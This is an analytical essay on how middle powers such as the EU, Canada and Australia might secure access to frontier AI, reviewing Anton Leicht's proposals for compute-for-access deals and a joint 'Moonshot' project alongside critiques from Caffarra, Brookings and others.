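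Dezernat Zukunft, a Berlin think tank, was more confident during the June cut-off. It argued that Europe should build on EUV lithography, and that the US could not simply cut Europe off because American AI companies need European customers. Access returned within weeks, but on security terms that Anthropic had settled with Washington. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points out that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy also reduces its bargaining power.

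### An alliance built on mutual need

In December 2025 the US State Department offered its allies something close to the bargain Leicht had proposed. Under an initiative called Pax Silica, partners would contribute chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing in exchange for access to American software and AI infrastructure. The Hudson Institute (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain as the first to sign, followed by Qatar and the UAE. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* puts the number of participants at 25. The Netherlands took part in the launch without signing, according to LexisNexis' *Pax Silica*, though the Elcano Royal Institute counts it as a founding member.

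In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht welcomes the idea. He believes that mutual need might hold the Western alliance together now that shared values no longer do. Allies would have to renegotiate more often, but the arrangement could survive changes of government as long as the allies kept producing something the US wanted. He doubts that a Democratic president would be much more generous, because security officials in any administration may hesitate to send powerful systems to allies who offer nothing in return.

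Leicht worries more about how to reach such a deal. Allies will compare it with the old alliance, which asked less of them, so he thinks the US must offer better terms than the exchange alone would justify. In the week he wrote, news came that Washington had stopped carrying out its technology agreement with Britain, which he had previously held up as a model, apparently to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign-policy matters. He also points out that officials can make these deals quietly while AI is a small part of the economy. A deal covering 1 per cent of GDP is already difficult, and one covering 20 per cent would be a major political issue.

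The biggest problem is that the US wants to bring home the same industries it is asking its allies to contribute. An ally that expects American demand to collapse in ten years will not build new factories to meet it. Close cooperation could speed up the collapse. If ASML helped the US manufacture EUV machines at scale, Leicht writes, the Dutch would be "signing away their advantage". Something similar happened to European exporters when Chinese companies bought their machinery, learned to make it and became competitors.

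Leicht treats this as a flaw in how Washington is carrying out the plan, but it seems to follow from the plan itself. When each side's security depends on the other needing it, each has a reason to need the other less.

### The permanent periphery

A government that distrusts such bargains may decide to rely on itself. Leicht argues in the Asterisk essay that a middle power could ruin its prospects this way without ever going through a crisis.

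A domestic AI developer cannot match the leading American companies, which use good models to build better ones and spend their revenue on more chips. To keep the developer in business, the government tells its own offices to buy from it, and later puts up barriers against American products. Suppose a machine-tool maker then has to use weaker AI than its foreign competitors. Its costs rise above theirs, so it asks for protection from imported tools. Carmakers then pay more for tools and ask for protection too. Leicht compares this to high energy prices, which have made the products of whole industries uncompetitive abroad.

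A country on this path still grows, and it can export enough to buy AI that is months or years out of date. But its exports buy a shrinking share of what the rest of the world produces, and its armed forces fall behind. It also loses bargaining power, because the great powers have no use for a second-best version of their own AI industry. Leicht concedes that this might seem "strangely acceptable" at first. His case against it depends on how much a country's relative position matters. People can reasonably disagree about how much it matters for living standards, but it matters a great deal for defence.

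Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries that later competed successfully abroad. Leicht answers that both were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, whereas an ageing European country would be trying to catch up with an AI frontier that is quickly moving further ahead. His example of failure, Latin America in the 1970s, is less convincing, because import barriers there lasted for decades and Brazil grew quickly behind them until the debt crisis of the 1980s.

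Brazil's computer policy supports Leicht's argument better. A 1984 law reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian firms, and the country's other businesses had to pay high prices for outdated machines until the government dropped the policy in the early 1990s.

The least certain step in Leicht's argument is that a preference for domestic AI will spread from government offices to private companies. A state can buy a domestic model for its tax authority without forcing exporters to use it. Leicht predicts that tougher barriers will follow, citing procurement rules in Europe and East Asia and EU proposals to "buy domestic" technology as signs.

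### Adoption and insurance

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball instead recommend that middle powers compete in adapting their economies and governments to frontier AI, where they argue these countries can still keep up and even lead. Middle powers do not control whether anyone builds the technology, but unlike the poorest countries, they have working industries and ministries to transform.

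The two authors call this the work of a generation and leave large questions open. They ask what arrangements could guarantee access to imported AI, how to reshape public services around it, and which bottleneck a given country could occupy. They also ask how a country can support its citizens when income moves from wages to profits, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI.

For workers, Leicht favours the Danish system of "flexicurity". Danish companies can dismiss people fairly easily, and those who lose their jobs get generous but temporary benefits and help with retraining. He prefers this to strict job protection, which would slow the adoption of AI. He admits that flexicurity would not be enough for people whose skills permanently lose their value.

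Flexicurity also needs strong public finances. Denmark funds it with some of the highest taxes in the world, many of them on income. It works when other industries grow as one shrinks, but it would be hard to sustain in Leicht's bleakest scenario, where jobs and tax revenue disappear together. Continuing income from a bottleneck would help, so the domestic plan depends partly on the success of the foreign one.

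Fast adoption also gives a country more to lose from another order like the one in June 2026, because its hospitals and factories would run on American models. Leicht accepts "deeply entrenched technological dependence" as part of the trade-off.

### Joining European factories to American models

By October 2026 Leicht had worked out a version of the bargain for European industry in *Alliance Engine*. He had been sceptical of "industrial AI", which he calls the watchword of "the world's most uninspiring AI strategies", but now sees some sense in it. Europe has factories, production data and engineers, and the US has the models. As Caffarra describes the proposal, European governments would push manufacturers into joint ventures with American developers, subsidise the ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Leicht expects allies with manufacturing capacity to share in the growth and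 gain leverage over the American AI industry. He no longer thinks hosting American data centres is enough, and calls it "not a geopolitical strategy".

On this view, the bargain should hold because each side needs what the other has. American companies want data-centre sites and a share of the industrial growth, so they would lose by breaking their word. Leicht made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He said supply-chain integration would create "some minimal mutual dependency", while countries that built their own models or shut out American ones could end up as "sufficiently useless allies".

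Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure, calls this "vassalage with better branding". Her second attack, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, published in November, focuses on what happens after a manufacturer signs. To be useful, the model must take in the company's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence, and it runs on computers that an American cloud company controls. Once this is in place, the manufacturer can no longer easily leave. She adds that contracts are almost never enforceable in the long term because circumstances change.

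Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a model saves a factory €100 million a year. If switching to a rival model would cost the equivalent of €10 million a year, the developer can raise its price by about that much before the factory leaves. If switching would cost €80 million a year, the developer can take most of the saving.

Caffarra's evidence is Europe's experience with American digital platforms. European businesses expected fair terms because a search engine needs websites and an app store needs apps. But there were two app stores and two million apps, so the stores' owners set the terms. This is a serious problem for Leicht's proposal, because each European manufacturer would negotiate its own joint venture, and American AI companies may well need European industry as a whole but do not need any one manufacturer.

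Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* takes a milder view of the same history. Google earned a lot of money in Europe, but Europeans got Search, Maps and Gmail, and the arrangement "has not worked so badly". The comparison is less reassuring for manufacturers because, unlike people who use Maps, they could be teaching a developer how to do their jobs, skills that it later sells to the manufacturers' competitors. Leicht saw this danger for ASML in December 2025.

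Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure, and she points to free models, many of them Chinese, that have narrowed the gap with American ones. This weakens her claim that manufacturers would be trapped. A company can threaten to switch to a free model that is nearly as good, provided it has kept its data and software portable, as Brookings recommends. Brookings also sees industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers, although China's strength there limits where they can compete.

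Making it easy to switch would answer much of Caffarra's objection, but it would also make it easier for the American side to walk away. Leicht is counting on the difficulty of leaving to keep Washington to its word.

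## Whether to import frontier AI or build it

A country that offers its factories in exchange for American models has already chosen to import its AI. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht defends that choice against two alternatives: making do with whatever models are easy to get, and building a national model.

He gives three reasons why good models are not enough. Companies with weaker AI will lose to competitors with stronger AI, much as a trading firm loses when its computers are microseconds slower. Government offices will face large numbers of AI-written filings, lawsuits and fake media, and will need equally good AI to handle them. Attackers will also use models they have stolen, jailbroken or downloaded for free.

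High-frequency trading is an odd guide to the rest of the economy, because the fastest trader takes most of the profit, while a machine-tool maker also competes on service, delivery times and reputation. The strength of the security argument depends on the attacker. A criminal with a free model has little advantage over a hospital that runs the same model, but a hostile state with a stolen frontier model does have an advantage over that hospital.

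Leicht thinks middle powers cannot build frontier models because they lack the capital, energy, chips, talent and software revenue. Even their most ambitious projects would at best match the computing capacity America had a year earlier.

Leicht worries most about governments that take AI seriously and put their hopes in a national champion, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere. A government that has ignored AI can change course after a shock, but one that has just spent a few hundred million on a domestic developer hears that things are going well and waits another year. This remains a prediction; he names no government that has put off an import deal for this reason. He would give such developers modest support that does not displace imports.

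### Three risks for an importer

Most AI imports today are free models, pay-per-use connections to a developer's servers, or ordinary subscriptions. None of these guarantees supply. Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover their own use and set minimum terms for private contracts. He sorts the risks by severity, because the remedies differ greatly in cost:

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | Remedy |
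|---|---|---|
| Overcharging: prices rise or the product gets worse | A predatory software company | Software that works with several developers' models, and data-centre deals that do not tie the country to one of them |
| Squeezed supply: the supplier keeps scarce computing power for other uses | OPEC | Suppliers in several countries, and more data centres at home |
| Cut-off: access stops altogether | Russia | Secure domestic data centres for security agencies, and a developer some way behind the frontier that allies keep as a shared fallback |

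Leicht thinks no country can fully insure itself against being cut off from imported AI. A country that ran its whole economy on its own models in peacetime would be "broke by the time wartime comes around".

The June 2026 order blurred these levels because it covered only Anthropic's newest models. A customer whose software could switch to another American developer lost much less than one tied to Anthropic. The ability to switch, which is the cheap remedy for overcharging, therefore also limited the damage from a cut-off, though it would not help against an order that covered every American developer.

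### Trading data centres for access

By May 2026 Leicht's main proposal for securing supply was what he calls compute-for-access. In *Cut Off* and his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a deal that would work like this:

1. The host country offers an American company a site, fast permits, and cheap or guaranteed electricity. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a strong offer, since a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months.
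2. The company pays for the building and the chips.
3. The developer guarantees "access parity", meaning that any model it sells on the American market also goes on sale in the host country.
4. If the developer breaks its promise, the host cuts the power and the company is left with an expensive building it cannot use.
5. If Washington tries to restrict access, the companies lobby for an exemption to protect their investment.

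The threat in step 4 is serious because a gigawatt of data centre costs roughly $50 billion at the prices Leicht gives in *The Moonshot*. But no contract allows a company to ignore an American export order, so against Washington the host has to rely on the lobbying.

Leicht prefers that middle powers deal with companies because agreements with the US government can break down over unrelated issues, as Britain's technology deal did. Companies have not been very reliable either. OpenAI backed away from its part of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. In June 2026 Leicht knew of no data-centre deal that guaranteed access.

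Tom Reed, who interviewed him, objected that Washington could overrule the developers. Leicht answered that the June cut-off had not broken access parity, because Americans lost the model too. He also argued that a government willing to let every American firm use a model has little security reason to keep it from allies.

The order is evidence against this reply, because it was aimed only at foreigners. If developers had already introduced the identity checks Leicht expects, the order would have produced the gap he thinks unlikely. He concedes that, for restricted models such as Mythos, a data centre would help less than shared security standards, including limits on a firm's ties to China.

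Some Europeans hoped to bring Anthropic to Europe after the Pentagon moved to bar it from defence work in early 2026. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht dismissed the idea. Anthropic had about a million chips coming online through one Amazon project, while all the EU's public AI supercomputers together had about 57,000. But he did want allies to host more of the American developers' computers, staff and business, because a country can more easily enforce a contract with a company that has assets on its territory.

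### The Moonshot

Within a week of the June order, Leicht published *The Moonshot*, a plan for middle powers to build their own frontier AI, which he had advised against. The plan assumes that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on the US to share it. If both are true, a country needs a frontier model of its own at almost any price. Leicht was not sure they were, but he thought the evidence was mounting and that sceptics like himself had dismissed the idea too readily.

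No government could pay for the project or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, and let Britain, Japan and South Korea join later. He expects those three to stay out at first because they still hope for good terms from Washington. Members would hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no right to take it back, so that the US could not easily buy them off one at a time.

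The money would go to a new company organised like an American AI lab and run by a few respected researchers. It would absorb teams from Mistral, Cohere and similar firms but would not build on their structures, because top researchers think those firms have failed to reach the frontier. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company and keep other officials from interfering. The governments would own the shares and could sell some later.

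Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 GW |
| Political compensation | 80 | Cheaper electricity, and payments to affected regions and workers |
| Staff | 65 | Founders, researchers and engineers, including the shares they give up by leaving American labs |
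| Interim compute | 25 | Rented chips and repurposed public supercomputers |
| Buyouts | 25 | Roughly half of the existing AI sector in these countries |
| Energy and grid | 13 | Electricity, grid improvements and power plants |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Leicht's total is sound, but some of the items in it are imprecise. He allots $10 billion to 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to only $3–4.8 billion over four years. The parts of his staff bill add up to $62.5 billion, not $65 billion. His $3 billion for electricity looks too low, since 5.5 GW running continuously at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $2.9 billion a year. None of these corrections changes the total by more than about 2 per cent.

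An error in the main cost, chips and data centres, would matter far more. If Leicht's estimate for these is off by half, the total changes by about $140–150 billion. He says he is no expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

The coalition could afford it. The annual cost is about half a per cent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, and Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025. But Leicht expects every six months of delay to add at least $100 billion, as chips get scarcer and the leaders get further ahead. By that estimate, the price in December 2026 is about $600 billion.

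The budget also runs out just as the project would have to start earning money. Leicht hopes for a frontier model about two years after launch, but being at the frontier "helps for about three months". After that the company needs revenue to keep up. He expects governments to be its first customers, and thinks they might have to shield it from American competitors. Elsewhere he says this kind of protectionism leads to the permanent periphery, but he accepts it here because he expects the protected product to be good this time.

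### The coercion shield

The project would need American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Some argue for selling advanced chips to China because a ban pushes China to develop its own. Europe would not have its own chips in five years with or without a ban, so the US would risk less by refusing its allies than by refusing China.

Leicht calls his answer a coercion shield. If the US blocked chip sales to the project, the coalition would hold back chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. The threat is aimed partly at Nvidia, which needs those supplies and likes having many customers, so it would have good reason to lobby for continued sales. For the shield to work, Washington would only have to decide that leaving the project alone was easiest. Leicht expects many Americans to assume that the project will fail anyway.

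These two parts of the plan work against each other. A threat to halt the world's chip production works only if Washington takes the coalition seriously, and then Washington can hardly dismiss its AI project as a joke. The founding members would also lack Japanese equipment and Korean memory, so their main leverage would be ASML, which has gained the Netherlands very little so far. Leicht calls the shield "a highly risky bet" because it uses up leverage that could otherwise secure access to American models. He has no answer in AI policy to wider retaliation, such as tariffs or an end to intelligence sharing over Ukraine.

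### Why he rejects a fast follower

A cheaper project could aim to stay a few months behind the frontier. Leicht thinks this would help a country least if the US restricted access to its best models, which is when the country would most need its own. It could no longer study or distil the US models, so it would fall further behind, and even a model just short of the frontier may not be good enough. If the US keeps selling its best models, buying them is cheaper than building a follower.

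A follower could develop its own model without copying anyone, but Leicht describes this as building a slightly worse frontier model than the leaders'. It would cost nearly as much, and the follower would never have a few months in the lead to earn the money back. He also doesn't think Washington would welcome a free model from an ally, since it would give every terrorist group and hostile state the leaders' capabilities four months later.

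His argument leaves out the cases between open access and a permanent lockdown. During an interruption of weeks or months, like the one in June, a slightly outdated model could keep hospitals and ministries running. Leicht recommended a shared fallback for this purpose in February, and even in *The Moonshot* he supports ordinary economic policy that encourages developers of such models. His case against relying on a fast follower in a lasting cut-off is strong, but his case against having one as insurance is much weaker.

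### What changed and what did not

Leicht says of his own plan that "none of this will happen", because no treasury will stake hundreds of billions on a technology it considers speculative. Reed wrote in a summary of the interview that Leicht thinks middle powers "should band together and build their own frontier models", but Leicht had told him that he was "not sold" on doing so yet.

Since the *Roadmap* of January 2025, Leicht's first choice has been for middle powers to leave frontier models to the US and use scarce inputs to bargain for access. He has become much less confident that there is time to arrange this. In February 2026 he called a cut-off of access a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility. Four months later, as he saw it, Washington imposed one as a side effect of a domestic security decision. In May he still said middle powers could not build a frontier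 model, but wanted them to keep some ability to build. By June he had estimated the cost of building one, and said he had expected at least another year to set up access deals.

In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Leicht asked whether the UAE or anyone else could become an "AI oil state" by hosting chips, and thought most other countries' plans were worse. A year later, he wanted countries to host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to AI models. He says he would back the joint project if governments actually wanted to build it and the US either blocked such deals or restricted chips even for allied data centres.

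### Using the coalition to bargain first

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj admires *The Moonshot* but fears that it will persuade governments to do nothing. He proposes that the same countries first pool their chokepoints, from Dutch chipmaking machines to Norwegian energy, and bargain together for access to American AI. The US could break up a coalition formed to bargain or to build by making separate offers to its members, but a failed negotiation costs far less than a failed $500 billion project. If the alliance held and the US still refused, the alliance could then build its own AI.

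This order makes sense and is close to Leicht's own, since he also wants to try bargaining before building. A bargaining coalition might also attract Japan and South Korea more easily, because it would not set up a rival to American AI. But on Leicht's figures, a year of negotiation adds $200 billion or more to the cost of building. The US could also use that year to find other suppliers, which would weaken the chokepoints that the coercion shield depends on.

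### Whether cheaper models would do

Most countries with model projects are not trying to reach the frontier. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that most adapt free models to local languages and data. In June 2026, it counted 21 projects that train models from scratch, all weaker than those at the frontier. Brookings argues that Chinese models close to the frontier cost so little that there is less commercial reason to spend heavily on building another general-purpose model.

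Leicht concedes that having an idea a few months late hardly matters if the product takes 24 months to come off the production line. He expects this to change as AI speeds up design and testing, because each lead would then help to produce the next. He also expects free models to fall further behind, since their developers have fewer chips and American labs have begun to stop others from using their best models for AI research. For now, near-frontier models look adequate for much of manufacturing. They are riskier in cyber defence, where an attacker who finds a flaw first may need only a few weeks to exploit it.

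### Smaller joint projects

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers share large training runs, data centres and testing but keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on power grids, hospitals, railways and other systems where it matters who is legally in charge. Governments would commit in advance to buying from the project, as airlines did with Airbus. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, so even a small share of that would be a large market.

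The plan gives up on matching the US but would still be expensive. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, not far from Leicht's figure, and admits that the most likely sources could supply only tens of billions. The plan's advantage is that grid software and factory robots are useful even if the underlying model is not the best. Brookings also opposes using chokepoints as a threat, because that would provoke the confrontation the plan is meant to avoid. Even so, Washington might object. In a draft letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026, the State Department tells partners that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations.

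Seven months before *The Moonshot*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a partnership of mid-sized economies could reach the frontier. They reason that training a model costs the same however many countries later use it, so countries gain by sharing the cost. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The blueprint also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. This figure includes people who moved to American labs long ago and would have to be persuaded to leave.

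The blueprint disagrees with Leicht most sharply about what a partnership would leave behind if it failed to reach the frontier. The blueprint calls the investment "not all-or-nothing", because the trained people, good data and useful computers would remain. Leicht thinks the result would be a fast follower dependent on subsidies.

Much of this disagreement is about cost. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster about $21 billion. It suggests that better research could make up for less spending. Leicht also counts the experiments, failed attempts and AI agents that a lab needs between one model and the next. If he is right about the cost, good data and trained people would be a poor return on $500 billion. They might justify a project costing a tenth as much, but it probably wouldn't produce a frontier model.

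### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have mostly paid for national projects and signed joint statements. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings does not expect the first to start operating before about mid-2028. Japan is backing Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to develop models for robots and industry. South Korea funds competing domestic developers.

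Cooperation between governments has been looser. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but that nothing binding followed. Canada and Germany have formed an AI alliance, which *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) describes as a bet by two middle powers. On 9 November, Canada and other countries issued the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere also joined.

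None of these steps amounts to the project Leicht describes. At the prices he uses, the full €30 billion for the European gigafactories would buy about an eighth of the chips he thinks a frontier model requires, and the EU plans to divide the money among up to seven sites.
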